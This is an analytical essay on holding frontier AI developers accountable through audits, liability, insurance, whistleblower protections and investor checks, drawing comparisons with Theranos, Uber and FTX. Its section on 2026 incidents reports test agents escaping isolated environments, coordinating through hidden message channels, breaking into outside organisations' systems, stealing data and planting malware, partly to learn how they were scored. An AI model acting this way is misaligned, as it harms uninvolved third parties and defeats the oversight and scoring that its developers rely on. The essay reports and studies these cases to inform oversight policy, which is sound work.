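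Shultz is more worried about fakes. He told the San Francisco Standard in October 2026 that a company could easily pretend to have AI abilities it lacked. Constantin (2026), in *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’*, quotes him on how hard it is to tell something new from "a ChatGPT wrapper", a product that mostly passes its users' requests to another company's model. Theranos did something similar when it ran most of its tests on other companies' analysers. Shultz thinks AI companies are harder to vet than Theranos was, according to World Journal's *「惡血」吹哨者舒爾茲警告：AI是新巨騙的溫床*, a Chinese-language summary of the interview.

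Shultz's advice suits investors in small startups better than investors in OpenAI or Anthropic. He wants investors to stop sending founders $100,000 after a half-hour coffee, and he blames Theranos's investors for giving Holmes power without doing their homework. A frontier developer cannot be a wrapper in his sense, because it trains the models that wrappers use. An investor can also test a released model within hours. Shultz's warning applies more strongly to a developer's claims about its safeguards and unreleased models, which an investor can't check without access inside the company.

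Customers learn less about a model's safety from using it than about its capabilities. A business that uses a model for a year without trouble learns that it suits ordinary office work, but almost nothing about whether it would evade its developer's controls or help a stranger build a weapon. People also cannot check some of the capability claims they depend on. Someone who asks a model about chest pain and cannot judge the answer is in much the same position as a Theranos patient who could not tell whether a blood test result was accurate.

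Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward reliable, trustworthy AI. The market should reward the reliability that customers notice. In the same filing, Anthropic was less sure about the return on safety research, which used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research in one week of July, as reported in Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Outsiders would struggle to tell a developer that doubled that share from one that only claimed to have done so.

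### Auditors with access

Financial auditors check claims that outsiders cannot check themselves. They read a company's private records and publish an opinion on its accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits of frontier developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine whole companies, including models that the public cannot use and how managers make safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

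The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach conclusions mainly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice in January 2026, and the proposed minimum |
| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
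| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The grades are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe anything from a week with the finished model to months inside the company. They also show that even the strongest audits now possible cannot rule out determined deception. METR's work inside Anthropic appears to go beyond the first level, though Anthropic's redactions show that auditors may learn far more than they can publish. Brundage and colleagues accept this in principle, and would give the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a shorter one to everyone else.

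Audits on these terms would have worked well in the earlier cases. An auditor with free access to Theranos could have compared the Edison's results with those of the commercial machines and asked which machines had processed the proficiency samples. An auditor at Uber could have asked who reviewed the recordings of its operators. Both would have been checking records, which requires no new science. AI auditors could likewise check whether a developer ran the tests it described, released the same version it had tested, and investigated the warnings.

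Auditors would find it much harder to judge whether the model is safe. Their access helps, as the experiment with the planted objective suggests, but a team inside the company still lacks a reference method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to design their own measures and keep them from being gamed. They say findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so each should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They propose occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automatic monitoring.

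If these audits worked, developers would have a reason to want them, because a good result would be more credible than an advertisement. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them, although companies still pay for their own audits.

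Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for favourable treatment, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested one such alternative. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random half of 473 plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes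 together, so the result does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered.

The AI industry could adopt the common fund fairly easily, with each developer paying in proportion to its revenue. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organizations have the necessary skill and developers would resist giving their most valuable secrets to an auditor they had not chosen. Rechecking would be harder still, because two honest teams can study the same AI model and reach different answers, whereas in Gujarat a second inspector could measure the same chimney and show that the first had lied.

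Many of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if audits became routine. But they have recommended a supervisor with power over themselves, which counts in their favour, and their experience is hard to replace. Until more people outside the developers and their current evaluators can do this work, a developer or regulator that falls out with one auditor will have few others to turn to.

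## What changes when the possible harm is catastrophic?

Auditors will miss some dangers in AI models, and this matters more when a model could do more damage. Theranos and Uber harmed identifiable people. Theranos had its customers' records, so doctors could order new tests, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.65 million to refund about 76,000 customers in Arizona. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. The settlement could not undo Herzberg's death, but both companies could afford their payments and stop the conduct that had caused the harm.

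AI developers warn about harm on a different scale. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or cause a disaster while pursuing a goal its developer never gave it. Millions of people could be harmed, many of whom might never have used the product or lived in the country whose laws governed the developer. Some of the harm could also be permanent, because withdrawing a model from sale would not recover stolen copies or end an epidemic that someone started with the model's help.

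The most severe warnings are about human extinction, which would leave no courts and nobody to compensate. But the threat of a lawsuit becomes a much weaker deterrent well before harm reaches that scale.

### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court awards the victims $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger award deters them no more than the smaller one. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company would weigh only the $100 million it could lose.

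In his model, a company spends *x* on safety, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best amount for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* will instead minimize something close to *x + p(x)y*. It spends too little because it counts only part of the loss.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by 2024. On average, the precaution prevents $5 billion of harm (0.05% of $10 trillion), five times its cost. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million on average. A developer worth $1 trillion saves $500 million.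 Neither would pay $1 billion for the precaution on financial grounds alone.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. If a court would accept the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then eliminates the developer's expected loss instead of halving it.

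| What the developer is worth | Average saving under strict liability | Average saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The precaution pays for itself once a developer is worth $2 trillion under strict liability, or $1 trillion under negligence. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's value at the offer price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, and its value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Anthropic would therefore have a financial reason to take this precaution under a negligence rule, but usually not under strict liability. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. However, a negligence rule works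 only if courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, and AI has few agreed standards.

The financial incentive is weaker still if nobody can trace the harm to the company. If investigators would identify the right developer only half the time, each saving in the table falls by half. Investigators could easily fail to identify the developer after an attack with a biological weapon, because the attacker might have used several models, or none.

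A company's market value is a reasonable measure of what its owners could lose, but victims could collect far less. Anthropic's shares would be worth little after a catastrophe. The roughly $249 billion in cash and short-term investments it had after its listing would cover about 2.5 cents of each dollar of a $10 trillion loss, and its suppliers would also claim part of that money.

Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident, but the damage far exceeded what the company could pay. Tepco had ¥120 billion of cover, and by 2016 the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much. The government provided money for compensation and took control of the company. A government that relied on an AI developer for its own work might also rescue it, and a developer that expected a rescue would have even less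 reason to be careful.

AI developers can more easily pay for smaller harms than most startups can. OpenAI, worth $1.25 trillion, would bear the full cost of a $10 billion accident, so lawsuits should discourage it from ordinary carelessness about as much as they discourage any large company. That may not be enough. In 2017, Uber was worth tens of billions of dollars and could easily have compensated a pedestrian's family, but it still removed the second operator from its self-driving test cars.

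### What insurers can cover

Insurance lets a company promise more compensation than it could pay by itself, but Anthropic told investors that this would probably not work for the worst cases. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The possible size of the losses is enough to make this warning plausible. Insurers worldwide collected about $7.2 trillion in premiums for every kind of risk in 2023, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost more than the whole industry's premiums for that year.

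Anthropic also has trouble insuring smaller losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with Anthropic, so these promises would not protect them.

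Even if insurers offered enough cover, a developer would have little reason to buy it. At a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion loss, the break-even premium for full cover is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most $1 trillion, so nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's model, a company in this position may rationally buy too little insurance or none.

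A government could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. In the example, the precaution would halve the premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the developer would spend $1 billion on it to save $5 billion. But this requires the insurer to see whether the developer took the precaution and whether it worked. If the insurer cannot tell, the developer pays the same premium either way, and full cover protects it from the consequences of carelessness. Compulsory insurance would then make the developer less careful than it would be with no insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again found that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what insurers can observe.

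Insurers can currently observe little about AI safety. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price. They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, and expect insurance to follow. Freedman has a stake in the idea because he runs Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of checking. But they are probably right that audits should come first, since an insurer that sets prices without reliable checks would reward developers for looking careful, whether or not they are.

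Insurers eventually learned to cover hacking. Ordinary policies first covered it by accident, then insurers excluded it, and then they sold separate cyber policies. According to National Law Review, the same stages are beginning in AI. But hacking produced a steady supply of claims that insurers could learn from, while an AI catastrophe might produce none until the first very large one.

### Proposals for stronger liability

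*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) looks to nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity for rules that could apply to frontier AI. One of its proposals is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A federal body would certify developers that met safety standards, and certified developers would have their liability capped.

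In the worked example, if AI developers' liability were capped at about $16 billion, the nuclear industry's current limit, the $1 billion precaution would save a developer only $8 million on average, however much the developer was worth. Nearly all the pressure to be careful would have to come from the certificate, so the certifying body would need to know which precautions matter. Kierans and colleagues accept that a cap does not limit the damage itself, but they favour it because it gives companies a reason to volunteer for inspection and makes some compensation quick and certain.

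The nuclear law also makes every reactor operator contribute after an accident at any reactor. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another and would raise more money than a single company could. But developers might also be tempted to keep quiet about one another's problems, since all of them would have to pay.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that developers' voluntary promises already have legal force. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. Courts can therefore expect more care than an industry usually takes. Federal guidance on AI risk suggests that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, and many had promised the White House that they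 would work with that guidance. By this argument, a developer without such a plan could already be negligent. This is a reasonable reading of the principle, but a court would have to accept that halting an AI system is comparable to buying a radio.

Victims would also need evidence. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI systems obtain the developer's documents, but abandoned it in 2025. The EU's AI Act gives regulators, but not victims, access to such documents.

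Some of Shavell's remedies look harder to apply to AI. If the worst accident would cost $10 trillion, requiring companies to own enough to pay for it would bar every AI developer, including any willing to pay the average cost of the harm they might cause. Courts could instead hold investors and suppliers responsible, which would put the wealth of companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia at risk. Shavell thought this would help only where investors and suppliers could control the company causing the harm. Anthropic's strategic shareholders generally have no votes, but they could still demand safeguards when they negotiate contracts.

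Prison frightens people who have no money to lose, but prosecutors do not always charge those who made the important decisions. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Herzberg's death. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Kierans and colleagues recognize that courts mostly act after harm occurs, and they also want regulation and company safety boards that have the power to halt development. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The groups will probably have trouble persuading a judge to act on a danger that has not yet hurt them.

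### What happened in 2026

So far, AI developers have harmed outsiders on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some of their usual safeguards reduced when the AI agents escaped their isolated environment. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also reached other outside organizations' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

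Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to get the test answers. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how OpenAI scored the test. Either way, some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, just as Uber's self-driving test put bystanders in Tempe at risk.

Hugging Face's security staff noticed suspicious activity, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it noticed too, and that it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). That was quick, but OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel's findings, report that OpenAI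 at one point rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI published a report in August, and METR and Redwood Research published another. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their independent account therefore leaves out most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

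Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models got into the working systems of real organizations. They stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody detected these break-ins when they happened, months before the review, and also mention a more recent incident at Meta.

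The harm to outside organizations was an externality, but none of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. Lawsuits can work for this kind of harm because developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a break-in, but victims can't sue if they don't know what happened. Freedman and Hadfield say that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That claim fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion.

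### Can society learn by trial and error?

Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot do the same with AI systems much more capable than themselves, because nobody would be left to correct the design if the first serious failure killed everyone.

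Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, contrast AI development with bridge building. A badly built bridge can kill many people but not a billion, and its engineers can estimate the worst outcome before they start. AI developers do not know the limits of what could go wrong. The authors compare them to people crossing a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, improve their detectors, and allow for mines they cannot detect. They found that developers' safety frameworks handled the first task best and did almost nothing about the last.

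They want each developer to estimate the total risk it creates, including from dangers it has not thought of, and to say what level of risk would make it stop. They note that NASA often publishes comparable figures, and they suspect that developers avoid such estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and governments. Developers might fairly object that the numbers would be guesses, but a decision about safety spending depends on such a guess. In the earlier example, halving the risk of a $10 trillion disaster is worth $1 billion to society only if the risk starts at one in 5,000 or higher. If it starts at one in 100,000, the precaution is worth just $50 million.

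Guesses about the chance of catastrophe differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds a superintelligent system with current knowledge, though they mostly assume this in their essay.

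Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because companies and professions need time to reorganize their work around it. They expect accidents, and expect regulators, courts and customers to respond as they did to dangerous cars and factories. They think companies will usually withhold important powers from an AI system until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs. They rely more on defences outside the model to counter misuse, such as email filters that catch scams no matter who or what wrote them.

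Narayanan and Kapoor regard losing control of AI as a speculative risk and doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on it, but they do not claim that a catastrophe is impossible. Because they are uncertain, they prefer measures that help society absorb many kinds of shock. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because one company's mistake would then affect everybody.

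Self-driving cars fit this account well. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Its competitor Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which had been more careful, now leads the American market. Careless companies hurt people, but institutions and customers corrected the industry before it did much more harm.

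That correction took years and depended on each car causing harm separately. Thousands of copies of an AI model can run at once, and a flaw in one copy is usually in all of them. Kapoor has objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because governments control the weapons centrally, the weapons have clear physical limits, and the disasters they cause are single events. Kierans and colleagues answer that they are comparing AI with nuclear power stations, where a private operator can cause an accident too expensive to pay for.

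The 2026 incidents partly support each side. Hugging Face noticed and recovered, outside groups investigated, and California sued, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI did not wait for its agents to prove reliable before giving them power. It reduced the safeguards on unreliable agents to test them, and failed to keep them isolated. At Anthropic, an accidental internet connection was enough to break the isolation. The United Nations panel correctly concluded that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems, but the incident does not show that more capable systems would cause a catastrophe. The dispute is largely about whether AI will improve slowly enough for people to learn from small failures before a large one is possible.

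### Do the people in charge share the danger?

Theranos's unreliable blood tests endangered patients, and an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but neither put Holmes or Kalanick in physical danger. The founders of AI companies say that a disaster could kill them and their families too, so they should care about preventing one even if no court could punish them.

Insiders' own exposure is still a very small part of the total harm. If a disaster would kill eight billion people, a founder who thinks only about personal survival counts just one of those deaths. The founder might also gain enormous wealth and influence if the gamble succeeds, while most of the other people at risk would not. Even insiders who fear for their own lives do not always stop. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his estimate, perhaps because he thinks he can reduce the danger from inside.

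Some people take risks for unselfish reasons, and delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei lost his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he hopes AI will speed up medical research. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases could accept some risk for the sake of others, but those others have not had a say in how much.

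Investors have even less reason to price in the worst case. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock warning to shareholders that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilization. Suppose an investor believes there is a 5% chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction. Selling Anthropic shares to buy government bonds would not help, because extinction would make the bonds worthless too. The danger lowers the value of everything the investor owns by about the same proportion, so it gives no reason to avoid Anthropic's shares in particular. The risk of a disaster that ruined Anthropic but not the rest of the economy would affect the share price much more.

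Competition weakens whatever restraint is left. Suppose five developers are racing, and each has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster if it hurries and 0.5% if it is careful.

| Developers that are careful | Chance that at least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| One | 4.4% |
| All five | 2.5% |

A founder who slows down alone gives up sales and talented staff to reduce the danger by about a tenth. Most of the risk to the founder's own life comes from the other four companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, saying a company that paused alone could lose its place without making the world safer. In this example the world becomes slightly safer, but that gain could disappear if the careful company's customers and engineers moved to a rival that hurried even more.

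Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in its IPO filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting its models' abilities could outpace safety.

If a rule bound all five developers, each founder would give up speed but gain protection from the other four, and the total risk would fall by almost half. Amodei asked for something like this in September. He wrote, as Moran quotes him, that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment. He also called the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely, and acknowledged that democracies will slow their own companies only so much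 while they feel a need to stay ahead of China.

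## Would the checks that caught earlier startups work on AI developers?

No rule yet slows all the developers together, so the public depends on somebody noticing when one of them goes wrong. At Theranos, laboratory staff in their early twenties noticed first. Their warnings led to a newspaper investigation, a federal inspection, the loss of the company's main partner and a criminal trial, but Theranos kept selling tests for more than two years in the meantime.

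### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined Theranos in the autumn of 2013, soon after university. Both saw the Edison fail its quality checks, and in April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes to object. Balwani sent a scornful reply, and Shultz and Cheung left around that time. Shultz had already written to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name, describing how Theranos handled its proficiency samples. An official answered that the practice would break the rules, but nothing changed at the company.

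In February 2015 a pathologist in Missouri who doubted the science in a magazine profile of Holmes contacted John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Carreyrou found Theranos's former laboratory director, then Shultz and Cheung. He also had his blood tested at a Theranos counter in Phoenix and at an established laboratory, and Theranos flagged four values as abnormal that the other laboratory found normal. Theranos's lawyers threatened his sources, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Holmes asked Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the Journal's parent company and had invested about $125 million in Theranos, to intervene. Murdoch left the decision to the editors, and the first article appeared in October 2015.

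Cheung had written to CMS, the laboratory regulator, that September, and its inspectors reached Newark within days. Walgreens stopped sending samples to Newark after CMS published its findings in January 2016, and in June it closed all 40 Theranos counters in its Arizona stores. The SEC sued Holmes in March 2018, and prosecutors indicted her and Balwani three months later.

Theranos sold about 1.5 million tests in Arizona, by the state attorney general's count, or roughly 50,000 a month while its counters were open.

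| Step | Date | Months since Shultz's email | Arizona tests sold since his email, at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreyrou gets the first tip | February 2015 | 10 | 500,000 |
| The Journal publishes | October 2015 | 18 | 900,000 |
| CMS reports immediate jeopardy | January 2016 | 21 | 1,050,000 |
| Walgreens closes the counters | June 2016 | 26 | 1,300,000 |
| Prosecutors indict Holmes and Balwani | June 2018 | 50 | 1,300,000 |

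Sales grew over time, so the early figures are probably too high. Most of these tests ran on ordinary analysers, and Theranos eventually voided or corrected only about a tenth of its Arizona results. Even so, many patients received inaccurate results after the company's staff had objected.

Carreyrou relied on the employees' accounts, Cheung's complaint helped bring the inspectors in, and Walgreens acted on the inspectors' findings. If the employees had kept quiet, the rest might have come much later. The prosecutors came last and protected investors better than patients, since the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

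### Why staff speak late

The University of St.Gallen study of startup fraud, by Janine Crivelli, Joakim Wincent and two colleagues, helps explain the delay. The researchers followed the Theranos case over 15 years, using court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and press reports. They found that employees rarely decided all at once whether to support or reject what they saw. At first, encouraged by colleagues, employees treated irregularities as temporary setbacks in a worthwhile project. Their loyalty faded as technical failures, secrecy and harm to customers accumulated and managers kept dismissing their concerns. Some then resigned, saved evidence or reported the company.

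The study covers only one company, and people who testify after a collapse may remember more doubt than they felt. Emails and messages from the time reduce that second concern. But a study of an exposed fraud cannot show how many employees elsewhere never got past the first stage.

AI developers' staff probably feel the pull of a mission at least as strongly. An engineer who believes that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones can easily excuse a rushed test, because the alternative seems to be a careless rival's model. The researchers also think employees misjudge fraud more easily where a startup lacks clear benchmarks, and AI safety has few of them. Shultz could check the Edison's results against the correct ones, but an engineer reading a strange transcript may not know whether it shows a dangerous model or a badly designed test.

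In another respect, AI staff can raise concerns more easily than Theranos staff could. Holmes treated doubts about her technology as disloyalty, whereas Amodei and Altman have both warned in public that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee can say the same without offending anyone. But accusing a particular manager of ignoring a particular result is probably much harder.

### What staff are free to say

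In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo had, could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken any shares back. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the terms.

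In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but no law yet covered many of the dangers that concerned them. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, accept open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes failed.

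California's SB 53 has given them part of this since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal agency or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Because the law also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, it protects employees who report a broken safety promise. An ordinary whistleblower law would not have protected the 2024 signers for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

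The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to notice a problem, as Shultz did, may fall outside it. It also does not cover talking to a newspaper. Carreyrou's article mattered partly because Shultz had already gone to the chief executive and a regulator, and neither had stopped the tests.

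### Shares and bargaining power

Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares outright and will earn another $6 million by staying three more years. Under OpenAI's old terms, leaving and criticizing the company could have cost them all $8 million. Without those terms, leaving would cost them the $6 million. Developers compete hard for staff, so a rival might replace most of that, but an employee who thinks nobody should be doing this work would have to give up the money.

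Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X in September 2026 and called for a pause before "superhuman" systems escaped their makers' control. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI developers used the post to advertise their safety work shortly before their planned stock listings. Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before the resignation, complained that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up.

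Coxon's warning gave regulators little to act on. Cheung told CMS about failed quality checks that an inspector could look up, whereas Coxon gave a judgement about a danger that his employer also acknowledged in public.

Staff have more power as a group. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated within days of his dismissal by threatening to leave. In July 2026 over 1,100 staff signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that came to mean coordinating to slow AI progress. Two months later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Altman agreed with him. The letter may have helped, though the Hugging Face attack happened the same month and would have pushed both men in that direction anyway. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. A safety team that refused to work on a launch would put more pressure on its employer,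 but its members would have to stay united while colleagues with shares to sell wanted the launch to go ahead.

A stock listing can make employees more willing to speak out in some ways and less willing in others. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Once the shares trade freely, an employee can sell them and live on the proceeds after speaking out. But if the share price falls after a public warning, colleagues may blame the person who gave it.

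### Reporters, inspectors and partners

Reporters have already exposed some of what AI developers wanted to keep private, including OpenAI's exit agreements and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Journal, which also exposed Theranos, reported the second story, although its parent company, News Corp, has had a content deal with OpenAI since 2024 that the paper valued at more than $250 million over five years. Carreyrou could test Theranos's product for the price of a blood test, and a reporter can test a released AI model just as cheaply. But reporters have no access to an unreleased model, and much of the evidence about its behaviour is in logs.

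Outside researchers can fill some of that gap. The Los Angeles Times credits Transluce, one of the groups that now assesses OpenAI, with revealing in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. Theranos had no comparable outside check, since few independent scientists could get an Edison. But AI developers have no equivalent of CMS.

Business partners were a weak check even at Theranos. In 2010 Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked to see Theranos's laboratory and to compare its results with another company's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead because its managers feared that a rival pharmacy chain, CVS, would sign a deal instead. Walgreens ended the partnership only after the government reported a danger to patients. Large customers of AI developers also have rivals to worry about, and several of the biggest sell to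 the developers or own shares in them.

### Investors who trust one another

Silicon Valley's venture firms mostly stayed away from Theranos, which raised nearly all of its money from other investors. Google's venture fund turned the company down after an employee visited a Walgreens as an ordinary customer and found that the test required more than a drop of blood. The fund's head described the visit only in October 2015, days after Carreyrou's article. Investors who find a problem have little reason to announce it, so the fund's decision did not protect people who bought Theranos tests.

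The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was harder to blame on outsiders, because it had raised more than $2 billion from experienced investors, including Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) explains how so many of them missed its problems. In a survey of nearly 900 venture investors, firms spent an average of 118 hours per deal on due diligence, the checking an investor does before buying, and called ten references. During the boom of the early 2020s many did far less, because founders could choose among investors and preferred quick, friendly ones. Firms therefore came to rely on "proxy due diligence", trusting a company because a respected investor had already bought in.

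Suppose ten funds each want to put $50 million into a company that has a 2% chance of being a fraud. Each fund's average loss from fraud is $1 million, so a thorough check that catches half of all frauds would save it $500,000. But the check takes weeks, which creates a 5% chance that the founder picks another investor, and the deal would earn the fund $25 million on average. Because the delay would cost each fund an average of $1.25 million, all ten skip the check, although one shared check would have saved them $5 million in total. The calculation also leaves out losses to customers and employees, who assume that somebody checked.

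Sequoia invested $214 million in FTX and missed its conflicts of interest with a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned. Tiger Global invested $38 million even after paying the consulting firm Bain to examine FTX. Such checks can fail partly because dishonest founders prepare for them. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) uses court records of founders prosecuted for fraud between 2000 and 2023 to describe how they build, perform and protect an illusion for the people they want to deceive. The visitor from Google's fund avoided the performance by arriving unannounced.

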